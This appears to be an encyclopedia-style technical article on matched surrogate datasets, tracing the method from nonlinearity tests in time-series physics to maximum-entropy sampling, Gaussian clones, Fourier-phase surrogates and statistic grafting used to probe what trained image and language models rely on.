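# Synthetic data matched to chosen statistics as a test of what a model relies on

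## What is a matched surrogate dataset?

A matched surrogate dataset is a synthetic dataset that keeps some chosen statistics of a real dataset and is random in every other respect. Researchers compare a trained model's behaviour on the real data with its behaviour on the surrogate to find out what kinds of information the model relies on. The idea is older than modern machine learning and comes from the study of irregular time series in physics.

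A researcher has a network that sorts photographs of animals into ten classes, including goldfish and huskies. For each class, she computes the average colour at every pixel position across the training photographs. She then generates new "goldfish" images by drawing each pixel independently at random, matching the real goldfish photographs only in the average colour at each position. The results look like coloured static with a tinge of orange, with no fins, scales or outline.

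If the network still assigns 70% of these images to the class whose averages they carry, where guessing would give 10%, then average colour alone is enough to produce many of its decisions. It may not have learned what a goldfish looks like. If it scores 10% instead, average colour is not enough, and the network probably needs something that the surrogate destroyed, such as outline or texture. We can't be certain, because this kind of static is unlike anything in the training set, and that alone could lower the score.

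Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) made a similar dataset in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. They generated synthetic goldfish images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by sampling each pixel independently from the values it takes across the goldfish class. The images keep the whole spread of values at each position, not just the average, but lose every relation between pixels.

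### Statistics and their order

Here, a statistic is any quantity computed from data, such as a mean, a covariance, or the frequency of a word pair. Its order is the number of variables it involves jointly. For images, x_i denotes the brightness of pixel i, and E denotes the average over images.

- The mean, μ_i = E[x_i], is first order.
- The covariance, E[(x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j)], is second order. It is positive when two pixels tend to be brighter than usual in the same images, as neighbouring pixels on one fish do.
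- The triple product, E[(x_i − μ_i)(x_j − μ_j)(x_k − μ_k)], is third order.

A pixel's variance counts as second order too, because it is the covariance of the pixel with itself.

Higher-order statistics can carry information that lower-order ones lack. Suppose two pixels take the values +1 and −1 at random, independently of each other. A third pixel always equals their product in class A and minus their product in class B. In both classes, all the means and all the covariances between different pixels are zero. The classes differ only in the product of all three pixels, which is +1 in A and −1 in B. A surrogate that keeps only the means and covariances would erase this difference.

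Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, argue that real image collections have a lot of structure beyond means and variances, in correlations among three or more pixels. There are also very many of these correlations. A 32 by 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, which have 3,072 means, about 4.7 million distinct variances and covariances, and about 4.8 billion distinct triple products.

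### Matching each class separately

The averages in the goldfish example are class-conditional, meaning that the researcher computes them separately for each label. If she had pooled all ten classes and matched the overall average, every surrogate image would come from the same distribution whatever its label. No classifier could then do better than guessing, so the score would give her no information about what the network had learned.

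Pooling also mixes statistics of different orders. Suppose the red value of one pixel averages 0.8 for goldfish and 0.2 for huskies, with equal numbers of each. The pooled mean is 0.5, and the gap between the class means adds 0.09 to the pooled variance. In general, the pooled covariance is the average covariance within classes plus the covariance of the class means. Pooling therefore turns a first-order difference between classes into a second-order statistic that is no longer tied to the labels.

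Pooled matching is useful when there are no labels or when the question concerns the data as a whole. Class-conditional matching is more informative for a classifier because it limits the information about the label to a known set of statistics.

Some of those clues may be shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the available data but not where people intend to use the model. If most of the goldfish in a training set swim in green aquarium water, green predicts "goldfish" in that set but fails for a goldfish in a white bowl. Average background colour is a first-order statistic, so a surrogate that keeps only class means would preserve this shortcut and remove nearly everything else.

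A high score on that surrogate shows that the network can use the colour, but not that it relies on the colour. Reliance is how much a model's decisions on ordinary data depend on a given kind of information. A network might respond to green when an image contains no other useful information, but still use the fish when one is present.

### Origins in time-series analysis

The method began as a way to guard against false discoveries of chaos. In the 1980s and early 1990s, physicists looked for deterministic chaos in many kinds of irregular measurements by estimating quantities such as fractal dimension. These estimates could be badly wrong on short and noisy recordings. An autocorrelated series, in which each value merely resembles the one before it, could be mistaken for chaos.

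In *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992) try to rule out a simple explanation of a time series, a more modest goal than proving chaos. This explanation, called the null hypothesis, might be that the series is random noise with linear correlations over time. They generate many surrogate series that share chosen properties of the real one, such as its mean, variance and frequency spectrum, but are otherwise random. They then compute one number, the discriminating statistic, on the real series and on every surrogate. If the real value lies far outside the range of the surrogate values, they reject the null hypothesis. They apply the procedure to measurements of superfluids, brain waves and sunspots.

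*Surrogate time series* (Schreiber and Schmitz, 2000) gives an artificial example that shows why such a control is useful. Schreiber and Schmitz generate a series by a linear rule, in which each value is 0.9 times the last plus Gaussian noise, and then cube every value. The result has violent bursts that a biologist might attribute to neurons firing in synchrony. But surrogates with the same set of values and the same autocorrelation burst in the same way, so those two properties fully account for the bursts.

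The statistics a surrogate preserves determine which explanation it tests. Shuffling a series in time keeps its values but destroys their order, so it tests whether the order matters. Randomising the phases of its Fourier transform keeps the mean, variance and linear correlations but not the exact set of values, so it tests whether the series is more than linearly correlated Gaussian noise. Other methods keep both the values and the linear correlations, as in the example of the bursts. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, still presents the subject as a progression of such tests, in which a series inconsistent with every simple hypothesis must come from some more complicated process.

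### The rank test

Theiler and colleagues measured how far the real series differed from its surrogates in "sigmas", the gap between the real value and the surrogates' average divided by the surrogates' standard deviation. Converting sigmas to a probability requires the surrogate values to follow a bell curve, and for many measures of nonlinearity they do not. Theiler and colleagues noted that ranking the real value among the surrogate values would be more robust, but they used sigmas because that needed less computing. Schreiber and Schmitz recommend ranking.

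Suppose a researcher expects a real series with hidden structure to be easier to predict than its surrogates. She generates 19 surrogates and computes a prediction error for all 20 series. If the null hypothesis is true, the real series is of the same kind as the surrogates, so it has a 1 in 20 chance, or 5%, of having the smallest error. She therefore rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level only if the real series has the smallest error. For a false-alarm rate α, a one-sided test needs at least 1/α − 1 surrogates. A two-sided test, in which either the smallest or the largest value counts, needs at least 2/α − 1, or 39 at the 5% level. The calculation holds for any distribution of the measure, but she must choose the measure without looking for one that makes the real series stand out.

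Failure to reject the null hypothesis is harder to interpret. Schreiber and Schmitz took monthly values of the Southern Oscillation Index, a climate measure linked to El Niño, from 1866 to 1994 and compared them with 99 surrogates, enough for a one-sided test at the 1% level. The real series was no more predictable than the surrogates. The process behind it could be linear, or it could be nonlinear in a way that prediction error doesn't detect. They thought the most likely explanation was that the climate is nonlinear, but that a single monthly series captures too little of it for the nonlinearity to show.

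A rejection can also mislead if the surrogates are badly made. In a shorter paper, *Constrained Randomisation of Time Series for Hypothesis Testing*, the same two physicists warn that any accidental difference between surrogates and data can be mistaken for a discovery.

### Exact matching and matching on average

Surrogate datasets can match the chosen statistics of the original data either on average or exactly. One can fit a model to the data and draw fresh samples from it, which match the statistics on average but each miss them slightly. Theiler and Prichard (1996), in *Constrained-Realization Monte-Carlo method for Hypothesis Testing*, call these samples "typical realisations". They use "constrained realisations" for samples that are each forced to have exactly the original's statistics.

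In the simplest example, shuffling the original series uses each value exactly once, so the surrogate has the same set of values. Drawing from the series with replacement repeats some values and omits others, so it matches the original set only on average.

For Gaussian data, enforcing the constraint takes one extra step. After drawing a sample with mean m and standard deviation s, we replace each value x with M + (x − m)S/s, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the real data. Every surrogate then has exactly the mean M and standard deviation S.

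Using surrogates that match the data exactly, rather than typical realisations, can change the test's result. Theiler and Prichard tested whether data were Gaussian, using the average fourth power of the values as the discriminating statistic. This statistic depends heavily on the variance. For data centred on zero, a Gaussian surrogate whose variance is 10% too high has an expected fourth power about 21% too high. With typical realisations, this irrelevant variation spread the surrogate values so widely that the test almost never raised a false alarm, when it should have done so 5% of the time, and it often missed non-Gaussian data. Exact matching brought the false-alarm rate to 5% and made the test much better at detecting non-Gaussian data. Theiler and Prichard also point out that constrained surrogates are unsuitable for putting error bars on an estimate, because they suppress variation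 that a repeated experiment would show.

For images, the statistics have to match across the whole collection for a class, because a single image has no class mean or covariance. In a large collection, the difference between these statistics and their targets is small. If a pixel has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, its mean over 5,000 independent surrogate images will typically miss the target by about 0.0035.

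### An example from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced a problem similar to that of the researchers looking for chaos once they could record from many neurons at the same time. During arm movements, the joint activity of neurons in the motor cortex appears to rotate, meaning that the point representing the population's state moves along an arc when plotted in a suitable plane. Some researchers thought this might help explain how the brain generates movement. But neural activity varies smoothly over time, neurons are correlated with one another, and each responds more to some movements than to others. Any data with these features might appear to rotate if someone searched for the best plane.

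Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) introduced a control to test this suspicion in *Structure in neural population recordings*. They treat the recording as a three-dimensional array of numbers, with dimensions for time, neurons and experimental conditions, such as the direction of a reach. Their surrogates match the means and covariances along each dimension. The covariance across time preserves smoothness, the covariance across neurons preserves their tendency to fire together, and the covariance across conditions preserves the similarity between responses to different movements. Everything else is random, including how the three dimensions interact. If the surrogates rotate as strongly as the real recording, the matched means and covariances are enough to explain the rotation. Bondanelli, Deneux and colleagues (2021) use surrogates of this family on recordings from mice in *Network dynamics underlying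 OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, and explain that the match holds on average, not in each sample.

The control has since become common. Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019), in *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech in people with paralysis*, used it when they looked for rotation in the neural activity of two people as they spoke. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (2021) compares recordings with 1,000 surrogates and reports that rotation that was significant in the full set of neurons was no longer significant when the researchers kept only as many neurons as they had muscle signals. The smaller sample gave the test less power to tell real structure from its surrogates, which is a reason to use the control carefully.

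### From data to trained models

In all these tests, researchers pick a measure, such as a prediction error or an index of rotation, and use surrogates to learn what structure the data have. Researchers can use the same method to study a trained model instead. They decide what structure the data will have and observe how the model responds.

Some recent work on time series already makes this change. *Deep learning for classifying dynamical states from time series via recurrence plots* (2025) describes three networks that label a series as periodic, chaotic, random and so on, from a plot of when the system returns close to an earlier state. When the researchers shuffled the non-random series in time, all three networks labelled most of them random. The values alone, without their order, were therefore not enough to produce the original labels. "Random" is also the correct label for a shuffled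 series, so the result is evidence in the networks' favor. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) uses surrogates with the original frequency spectrum to check whether a model of brain signals relies on the signals' timing and the relations between electrodes, or only on information in the spectrum.

Belrose and colleagues do the same with image classifiers and language models, training them on real data and testing them on synthetic data whose statistics match those of the real data up to a chosen order. In their discussion of images, Batterman and Woodward separate two questions. The first is whether higher-order correlations are enough to tell cats from dogs. This is a question about photographs and could be settled without training a particular network. The second is whether a given network has found those correlations,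 which depends on the network because a model can ignore structure that is present in the data.

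## How are surrogates built from means, covariances and other constraints?

To build a matched surrogate, a researcher has to decide what "random in every other respect" means, because infinitely many distributions share a given mean and covariance, and some have a lot of further structure. For example, a class of real photographs matches its own statistics perfectly but would be useless as a surrogate because it keeps all its other structure.

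The usual method is to draw surrogates, called maximum-entropy samples, from the distribution with the highest entropy among all those that have the required statistics. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x), measures how unpredictable a draw from the distribution p is. The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed this principle of maximum entropy in 1957 as a way to assign probabilities from partial knowledge without assuming anything more.

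### The form of the solution

Suppose we require the averages of K quantities f_1(x), …, f_K(x) to equal m_1, …, m_K. We introduce a multiplier λ_a for each requirement and a multiplier λ_0 for the condition that probabilities sum to one, and maximise

−Σ p(x) ln p(x) − Σ_a λ_a [Σ p(x) f_a(x) − m_a] − λ_0 [Σ p(x) − 1].

Setting the derivative with respect to each p(x) to zero gives −ln p(x) − 1 − Σ_a λ_a f_a(x) − λ_0 = 0, and therefore

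p(x) = (1/Z) exp[−Σ_a λ_a f_a(x)],

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one and the λ_a take whatever values produce the right averages. To see that no other distribution does better, take any q with the same averages. Its entropy is at most −Σ q(x) ln p(x), an inequality that holds for any two distributions. But ln p(x) depends on x only through the f_a, which have the same averages under q as under p, so this upper limit is just the entropy of p.

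For example, suppose a pixel can take the brightness levels 0, 1 and 2 and must average 4/7. The maximum-entropy solution has the form exp(−λx), so each step up in brightness multiplies the probability by the same factor. A factor of ½ gives probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which have the right average. Probabilities of 5/7, 0 and 2/7 have the same average, but they also rule out the middle level, which the constraint doesn't require. Their entropy is 0.60 nats, compared with 0.96 for the maximum-entropy solution.

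Physicists call the sum in the exponent the energy. If we fix only the means, the energy is Σ h_i x_i, so the exponential splits into one factor per variable and the variables are independent. Fixing the covariances as well adds terms J_ij x_i x_j, which link variables in pairs, and fixing the means of triple products adds terms that link three. In general, fixing the means of products of up to k variables gives an energy with interactions among at most k variables.

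When the variables can take any real value, a quadratic energy gives a Gaussian. Completing the square turns the exponent into −½(x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ), where μ is the required mean and C the required covariance matrix. So the Gaussian is the most random distribution with that mean and covariance.

Interactions between pairs can produce correlations in larger groups. Meshulam and Bialek (2024), in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, describe recordings of 40 neurons in a salamander's retina, each classed as active or silent in every 20-millisecond window. Almost all the correlations between pairs were below 0.1, yet ten neurons were active together about 1,000 times as often as predicted by a maximum-entropy model that matched only the neurons' mean activity. For groups of ten neurons, a model that also matched the covariances fitted so well that it would take thousands of observations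 to tell it from the data. A second-order surrogate can therefore reproduce many higher-order regularities if they result from interactions between pairs.

### Gaussian clones

A Gaussian clone is a set of samples drawn from one Gaussian per class. For each class, the researcher flattens the images into lists of d numbers, computes their mean μ and d × d covariance matrix C, and finds a matrix L such that LLᵀ = C. To generate a sample, she draws a vector z of d independent standard Gaussian numbers and outputs x = μ + Lz, which has covariance LLᵀ and therefore matches C.

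For two pixels with standard deviations of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.8, this gives x₁ = μ₁ + 0.2z₁ and x₂ = μ₂ + 0.2(0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂). The shared number z₁ makes the pixels brighten together. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, the second pixel keeps its standard deviation of 0.2.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) built clones of this kind for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. They apparently sampled each colour channel separately. If so, the clones also lack the covariances between colours.

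Gaussian samples can take any value, but pixel values must lie between 0 and 255, so Refinetti and colleagues set negative values to 0 and values above 255 to 255. This clipping changes the statistics the clone was supposed to match. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2 falls below zero in 31% of draws, and clipping those draws raises its mean to about 0.14.

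### Independent pixels

The synthetic goldfish that Belrose and colleagues made by drawing each pixel independently are also maximum-entropy samples, but here the constraints are the marginals, meaning the distribution of each pixel on its own. By Sklar's theorem, any joint distribution can be described by its marginals and a copula, a function that describes how the coordinates depend on each other. With the marginals fixed, entropy is highest when the coordinates are independent.

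Belrose and colleagues treat this independent coordinate sampling as a first-order method, though it preserves each pixel's full marginal distribution, including its variance. In a 64 by 64 colour image, only 12,288 of the roughly 75 million distinct second-order statistics (variances and covariances) are variances, but a network could still respond to a pixel's variance and not its mean.

Another method fixes only each pixel's mean and range. The maximum-entropy density on the interval from 0 to 1 is then proportional to exp(−bx), with b chosen numerically to give the right mean. A mean of 0.5 gives b = 0, so all values are equally likely. For a mean of 0.3, b is about 2.67, and the density at black (0) is about 14 times the density at white (1).

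### Keeping covariances and a valid range

Combining the range limit with a full covariance matrix is harder. For one pixel with a given mean and variance, the density has the form exp(−λ₀ − λ₁x − λ₂x²) on the interval. This density is often a truncated bell curve, but it becomes U-shaped when the variance is large. Belrose and colleagues know of no formula for the multipliers when there are many pixels.

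They therefore skip the formula and optimise a batch of synthetic images directly. At each step they compare the batch's mean and covariance with the targets, and estimate its entropy from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour, using the Kozachenko-Leonenko method. They then adjust the pixels with a gradient step to bring the statistics closer to the targets and push the images apart, while keeping every pixel value within range. The entropy term matters because a batch of copied training photographs would also satisfy the constraints.

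How realistic the surrogates look depends on the dataset. When only the means, covariances and range are fixed, synthetic versions of MNIST's handwritten digits are clearly recognisable, those of photographed house numbers are less so, and those of CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes.

The optimised batch is only approximately a maximum-entropy sample. Older samplers have better guarantees because they move samples at random under the energy until they settle into the right distribution. That takes far too long in high dimensions when the energy has many separate low-energy regions, and researchers must repeat it whenever they adjust the multipliers. Gradient descent on the mismatch alone is faster, but Lempereur, Cuvelle–Magar and colleagues (2026) point out in *MGD* that it isn't guaranteed to reach maximum entropy.

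Lempereur and colleagues propose a compromise that starts from Gaussian noise and steers the samples so that the chosen averages move steadily from those of noise to those of the data, adding fresh noise throughout. They show that, under suitable assumptions, the samples approach the maximum-entropy distribution as this added noise gets stronger, but the computation required grows with the square of the noise level. They have applied the method to share prices, turbulent flows and maps of the cosmos, but not to the labelled photographs used to test classifiers.

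### The obstacle above second order

The next step would seem to be a third-order clone, which would match the data's means, covariances and third-order statistics and add nothing beyond them. A Gaussian adds nothing beyond second order in the sense that all its cumulants above the second are zero. A cumulant of order k is the part of the kth-order statistics that lower orders do not account for. For one variable, the third cumulant is E[(x − μ)³] and the fourth is E[(x − μ)⁴] − 3σ⁴, where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation.

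No distribution has a non-zero third cumulant and zeros from there on. We can see this for a single variable with mean zero. Its cumulants κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the coefficients in the series

ln E[exp(tx)] = κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …

Since exp(tx) is at least 1 + tx, its average is at least 1 when x has mean zero, so the logarithm of that average is never negative. But if κ₂ = κ₃ = 1 and the cumulant series stopped there, the logarithm at t = −4 would be 8 − 10.7 = −2.7, so no such variable can exist. Refinetti and colleagues cite the general theorem that the series has one term, two terms or infinitely many.

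This rules out setting the higher cumulants to zero, but it doesn't rule out matching third-order statistics. If pixels have a limited range, a maximum-entropy distribution can have prescribed third-order statistics, and the constraints then determine its higher cumulants. If the range is unlimited, this construction fails because a cubic term in the energy makes the probability grow without bound in one direction.

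Belrose and colleagues made range-limited samples that match third-order statistics. For 64 by 64 colour images, the table of triple products has 12,288³ entries and takes up nearly eight terabytes, so they matched it one slice at a time. This took 36 hours on one graphics processor, while the second-order version took about a minute.

Refinetti and colleagues instead trained ten generative adversarial networks (GANs), one for each class of CIFAR-10. In a GAN, one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The standard training method gave attractive images with the wrong covariance, and sometimes the wrong mean. A variant, the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), brought both close to their targets. As a further check, they tested a classifier on the WGAN images. Its accuracy was 80%, compared with 94% on real CIFAR-10 images.

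Their closest approximation was an existing set of images from a diffusion model, which turns noise into images in many small steps. A network trained only on these images scored 89% on real ones, while the same kind of network trained on real images scored 95%. Another classifier had labelled the generated images, so their classes depend partly on what it had learned.

These datasets can be ranked from crude to close approximations of the real images, but nobody knows exactly which higher-order statistics each one matches. If a network behaves differently on the WGAN images than on the real ones, we therefore can't attribute the difference to statistics of a particular order.

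### Grafting statistics onto real images

The methods so far delete information. Grafting edits real images of one class so that chosen statistics match those of another, while changing everything else as little as possible. Belrose and colleagues do this with optimal transport, a way to turn one distribution into another while moving its samples the least distance on average.

Let the original class P have mean μ_P and covariance C_P, and the target class Q have mean μ_Q and covariance C_Q. The map is

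T(x) = A(x − μ_P) + μ_Q, where A = C_P^(−1/2) (C_P^(1/2) C_Q C_P^(1/2))^(1/2) C_P^(−1/2).

The power ½ denotes a matrix square root. The edited images have covariance A C_P A, which multiplies out to C_Q. Other matrices would also produce C_Q, but this one minimises the average squared distance between each image and its edited version. The formula is the exact transport map between two Gaussians, but it gives the right mean and covariance for any class with finite variances. Ten classes require 90 maps, one for each ordered pair.

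For a single pixel, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose the pixel has mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1 in class P, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2 in class Q. A value of 0.4 in P becomes 0.5 + 2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.7 in Q. Both values are one standard deviation above their class mean. A value of 0.6 would become 1.1, which is outside the valid range.

Coordinatewise quantile normalisation avoids this problem by working with ranks. If F_P and F_Q are the cumulative distributions of one pixel in the source and target classes, a value x becomes F_Q⁻¹(F_P(x)). For example, a pixel brighter than 80% of dog values at that position gets the value brighter than 80% of goldfish values there. Every new value is one that the pixel could take in the target class, and the correlations between pixels stay largely intact. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, a Pekinese edited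 towards goldfish is still recognisably a dog but has reddish fur.

This edit changes the pixel's whole marginal distribution. The smallest edit that moves the mean to a target adds the same amount to the pixel's value in every image, caps any value that passes 1, and shares the shortfall equally among the rest. If the values in three images are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the target mean is 0.7, the edited values are 0.4, 0.7 and 1.

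### Randomising Fourier phases

All these constructions use statistics of a whole class, but Fourier surrogates start from a single series or image. The Fourier transform writes a series as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. The researcher keeps the amplitudes, draws new phases uniformly between 0 and 2π, and transforms back. (Waves come in matched pairs, whose phases must be opposite for the result to be real numbers.)

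The squared amplitudes make up the power spectrum. By the Wiener–Khinchin theorem, the power spectrum and the autocovariance are Fourier transforms of each other, so preserving one also preserves the other. Spikes and edges are lost because they form only where many waves line up.

For images, a Fourier surrogate keeps less than a Gaussian clone, which keeps the covariance of every pair of positions across the class. The surrogate keeps only an average over all pairs with the same separation. For data with several channels, adding the same random phases to each channel preserves the correlations between them.

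The transform also treats the data as one period of a repeating pattern. If the first and last values of a series are far apart, the jump between them becomes part of the spectrum, and randomising the phases spreads it over the whole surrogate as fine ripples. In an example of 1,500 points, Schreiber and Schmitz removed the ripples by choosing a stretch of 1,350 points whose ends matched. Photographs have the same problem, because their opposite edges seldom match.

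Randomising the phases also tends to make the values Gaussian. An early remedy by Theiler and colleagues gives the series Gaussian values in the same rank order, randomises the phases, and then restores the original values by rank. But this flattens the spectrum. In a test on strongly correlated series for which the null hypothesis was true, Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, found that it led to false rejections 66% of the time instead of 5%. They proposed an iterative version:

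1. Shuffle the original values at random.
2. Take the Fourier transform, replace its amplitudes with those of the real series, keep the phases, and transform back. The spectrum is now right, but the values have changed.
3. Replace the smallest value with the smallest original value, the next smallest with the next, and so on. The values are now right, but the spectrum has shifted slightly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the order of the values stops changing.

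About seven rounds brought the false-rejection rate to 5%. A finite surrogate can't satisfy both constraints exactly unless it is the original series shifted in time, so any other surrogate has a small error. Schreiber and Schmitz warned that the procedure might succeed partly by arranging the phases non-randomly.

In *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases*, Räth and Monetti (2008) plotted each phase against the next for surrogates of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Random phases would have given an even scatter of points, but surrogates from both methods showed patterns.

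These patterns can change the outcome of a test. In *Revisiting algorithms for generating surrogate time series*, Räth, Gliozzi and colleagues (2011) used each method to make 200 surrogates for the X-ray brightness of a galaxy and 200 for daily returns of the Dow Jones index. In the worst case, 138 of the 200 iterative surrogates had phase correlations more than three standard deviations from zero, where chance would produce about one at most. Neither method detected nonlinearity in the real series. When Räth and colleagues instead converted the data to Gaussian values and then randomised only the phases, the real series differed from the surrogates by up to eight standard deviations for the galaxy and six for the Dow Jones.

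They recommend using this simpler surrogate and testing separately whether the original values are Gaussian. Räth and Monetti offer an alternative that resets the phases to random values in every round and lets the spectrum drift slightly.

### Estimating covariances from limited data

A covariance matrix can have more entries than the data can be used to estimate reliably. A 64 by 64 colour image has 12,288 coordinates, so its covariance matrix has about 1.5 × 10⁸ entries. Belrose and colleagues assembled a dataset with 20,000 images per class for estimating these matrices, which is only 1.6 images per coordinate. CIFAR-10 has the same ratio, with 5,000 training images per class and 3,072 coordinates.

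The errors may be small in individual entries, but together they distort the covariance matrix. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that variances estimated from 1.6 images per coordinate would range from about 0.05 to 3.2. Grafting is particularly sensitive to this because its formula divides by the square root of the covariance, which magnifies directions whose variance is underestimated. With fewer images than coordinates, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, so the formula would divide by zero.

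Belrose and colleagues reduce the error in the estimated covariance matrix by shrinkage, which replaces the matrix with a weighted average of itself and a simpler one, such as a multiple of the identity. This pulls extreme variances towards the middle. The surrogate's covariance therefore differs from the sample's, but is meant to be closer to the population's.

Large images remain impractical even with shrinkage, because the memory for a covariance matrix grows with the fourth power of the image's side length, and the computing time for the Gaussian transport map grows with the sixth. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, one class's matrix would have about 23 billion entries and take up about 90 gigabytes.

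### Checking a surrogate

The first check is to recompute the chosen statistics on the finished images, after any clipping, rounding or resizing. Some mismatch with the real data is inevitable. To judge how much is acceptable, the researcher can split the real images of a class at random into two halves and measure how far their statistics differ. If the surrogate's statistics differ from the real data's by much more than that, the match isn't close enough.

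It is harder to check that a surrogate matches nothing else. One way is to measure something the construction should have made random. In a Gaussian clone, any weighted sum of pixels should follow a bell curve, so its third and fourth cumulants should be close to zero. For Fourier surrogates, a plot of neighbouring phases should show no pattern.

Researchers can also test for leakage, which is information that a surrogate was meant to destroy but still carries. They construct second-order surrogates from artificial data whose classes differ only in a statistic the surrogates should not preserve, such as the product of three pixels in the earlier example. They then train a new classifier on some of these surrogates and test it on others. If it does better than guessing, the construction is leaking information.

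Surrogates made by optimisation or by generative networks also need a check for copying. Lempereur and colleagues note that diffusion models can memorise their training samples when data are scarce. A memorised photograph reproduces the original's statistics of every order, not just the chosen ones. Comparing each synthetic image with its nearest training image will reveal close copies.

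## What can a model's score on surrogate data show?

Researchers can train a model on a surrogate dataset, test a model on one, or do both. Each design addresses a different question, even when the surrogate is the same.

### Three designs

A researcher can train a model on real data and test it on surrogates. The model stays the same throughout, so the result shows what this particular model responds to. Belrose and colleagues used this design for their image classifiers.

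Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, made this comparison with a denoiser, a network that learns to predict the noise added to an image. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the denoiser had the same test loss on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs as on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. Because a denoiser needs no labels, they matched these statistics across all the photographs rather than class by class. They concluded that the network was not yet using any other statistics. Later, its loss on the photographs fell below its loss on the Gaussian samples. Differences that cancel out could also produce equal average losses, but they would be unlikely to cancel for 1,000 steps.

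Training on surrogates and testing on real data instead shows how much a model can learn from the kept statistics alone. Refinetti and colleagues trained a network on their Gaussian clone of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the real photographs. For about 50 steps, it did as well as an identical network trained on the photographs, so means and covariances were enough to reach that accuracy. The two networks could still have learned different rules, since networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes.

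The names "Train on Real, Test on Synthetic" and "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real" come from Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017), in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*. They wanted to judge the quality of a generative network and pointed out that the two scores can disagree. Suppose a generator produces only one flawless version of each handwritten digit. A classifier trained on real digits will recognise all ten images, but one trained on those ten will fail on a lot of real handwriting. Surrogates with too little variety would have the same problem.

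Training and testing on surrogates measures how much information about the label they hold for a given kind of model. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, express this in bits. They train one model on the inputs and another on empty inputs, which can learn only how common each label is. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

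where V is the family of models, H_V(Y) is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the second model gives to the correct label, and H_V(Y|X) is the same average for the first model. The family matters because encrypting a text removes none of its information in the usual sense, yet makes that information useless to a model that can't decrypt it.

One of their examples uses pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, where the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs labelled as implication, the language model BERT obtained an average of 1.19 bits from both sentences and 0.57 bits from the hypothesis alone. The hypothesis should reveal little without its premise, so the people who wrote the dataset must have left clues in it. But we can't tell from this result whether a model trained on both sentences uses those clues.

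Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, show why the information in a dataset doesn't determine what a model will use. They built artificial data with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, which they amplified to make it easier to extract. They then tested trained networks on a 30-by-30 grid of inputs covering every combination of the two features' chosen values. With enough amplification, the networks relied more on the shortcut than on the better predictor. Similarly, in images of a coloured circle and a smaller coloured square, a network relied too heavily on the circle, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

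### Grafting and deletion

Belrose and colleagues propose two criteria for saying that a model uses statistics up to order k:

1. If we graft the first k orders of statistics of class B onto examples of class A, the model should treat those examples as members of B.
2. If we delete the information in all higher orders, the model's performance should not suffer.

Grafting tests whether the low-order statistics can change the model's decisions, and deletion tests whether the model can still classify correctly when everything else is removed. For grafting, Belrose and colleagues count an answer as correct if the network predicts the target class, B. With ten classes, an edit that had no effect would score far below the 10% chance level, because the network would still predict the original class.

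### The Taylor argument

Belrose and colleagues motivate these criteria by writing a model's expected loss as a sum over the moments of the data. The loss L(x) measures how wrong the model is on input x. For a single variable with mean μ, the Taylor series is

L(x) = L(μ) + L′(μ)(x − μ) + L″(μ)(x − μ)²/2 + L‴(μ)(x − μ)³/6 + …

Averaging over the data removes the second term, because deviations from the mean average to zero:

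E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ)E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

The mean still matters, because it determines where we evaluate L and its derivatives. For many variables, the general form is

E[L(x)] = Σ_α [(∂^α L)(μ)/α!] E[(x − μ)^α],

where α lists how many times each variable appears in a product. The covariance of two pixels, for example, goes with the derivative of the loss with respect to both. For a classifier, we can apply the formula to each class separately, since the loss depends on the label.

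If a surrogate matches the real data's moments up to order k, the two sums can differ only in their later terms. When those terms are small, the model has nearly the same expected loss on both datasets, as the deletion criterion requires. Similarly, if we give examples of class A the low-order moments of class B and score them with B as the correct answer, the model's expected loss should be close to its loss on real examples of B.

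The argument requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that its Taylor series reproduces it, and the series to converge over a wide enough range of inputs. The data must also have finite moments of every order, which is true of any data with a limited range. Many networks don't meet the first condition because they use ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and has a sharp corner at zero. Belrose and colleagues reply that analytic functions can approximate ReLU as closely as we like. But closer approximations have larger higher derivatives near the corner, so the low-order terms of the series may no longer dominate.

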